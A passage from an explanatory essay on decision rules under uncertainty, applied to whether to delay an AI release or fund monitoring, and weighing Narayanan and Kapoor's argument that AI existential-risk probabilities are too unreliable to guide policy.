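| Choose the option with the best worst case | Delay ($6 billion against $10 billion) |
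| Minimise the largest regret, meaning the extra cost compared with the best option for that probability | Delay ($0.95 billion against $4 billion) |
| Weight the worst and best cases | Delay if the worst case gets more than 19% of the weight |
| Keep every option that is best for some probability in the range | No decision |

The best-worst-case rule is cautious, but it uses only the top of the range. Under this rule, the company would pay up to $5 billion for the delay even if only one adviser in fifty believed the 10% estimate. The result also depends on which worst cases somebody thought to list. If delaying might let a careless rival release first, at an expected cost of up to $12 billion, the company would release now under the same rule.

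Minimising regret takes some account of the losses from needless caution, but adding a third option can change which of the original two ranks higher, even if nobody would choose the third. Keeping every defensible option best reflects how little is known, but somebody still has to choose one, perhaps the one that is easiest to reverse.

The weighting rule implies a probability. In this decision, giving the worst case 19% of the weight is equivalent to assuming a 2% chance of an accident, because the two options cost the same at either value. A company that can't justify the 2% should find the 19% no easier to justify.

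An adviser who reduces a range of probabilities to its median can change the decision without knowing it. If every part of the range from 0.1% to 10% is equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the median is 1%, which favours releasing now. But the right figure for expected cost is the mean, which is about 2.15% and narrowly favours the delay.

### Are the estimates too unreliable for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not base policy on estimates of existential risk from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways to get a probability. The first is to use past cases, which works for asteroids, but no past event is enough like an AI takeover. The second is to use a theory, which requires understanding the mechanism, and nobody has such a theory for an AI takeover. The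 third is personal judgement, which they regard as a feeling expressed as a number, even when it comes from people who have forecast ordinary events well.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable citizens can reject. They therefore favour policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

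The usual reply is that governments can't avoid relying on probabilities. A government that refuses the $1 billion delay is acting as if the chance of an accident were below 2%, and the unreliability of the estimates doesn't justify assuming that the chance is zero.

This reply proves less than it seems to. A refusal implies a figure below 2% only if the person accepts the rest of the calculation. Someone who thinks the delay would remove a tenth of the risk instead of half has a break-even probability of 10%, and can refuse while believing the chance is 5%. Someone else may refuse because the law doesn't allow it. Even a decision made by tossing a coin implies some probability, so the fact that a decision implies a probability is no reason to trust an expert's figure.

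Each side is right about one of the two example decisions. In the forecasting tournament on extinction, the experts put the risk from AI at 3% and the superforecasters at 0.38%. If two panels differed that much about the accident, they would give opposite advice on the delay, and a minister could not use the forecasting record to decide which to follow. Narayanan and Kapoor's warning applies fully to that decision. But both panels would support the monitoring, because even 0.38% is more than nine times the break-even probability for monitoring.

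Narayanan and Kapoor's test is too strict for cheap precautions. It would allow the monitoring if the monitoring also prevented everyday fraud. If the only benefit was a lower chance of the accident, the monitoring would fail the test, because it would do almost no good if the risk were negligible. Yet it is worth its cost on either panel's estimate. Rejecting it would then mean acting as if the chance of the accident were below 0.04%, and that needs as much defence as any expert's 3%.

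The political objection is stronger, and a better estimate wouldn't remove it. Citizens can reasonably ask for more than a disputed number before a government bans something. But the people who bear the risk of an accident haven't agreed to that risk either, so the objection doesn't automatically favour leaving things as they are. A government can at least publish the break-even probability for each measure it adopts or rejects. Suppose a ministry refused the monitoring and then ordered the delay. The first decision implies a probability below 0.04% and the second implies one above 2%, so anyone could see that the two were inconsistent and that the ministry needed to explain why.
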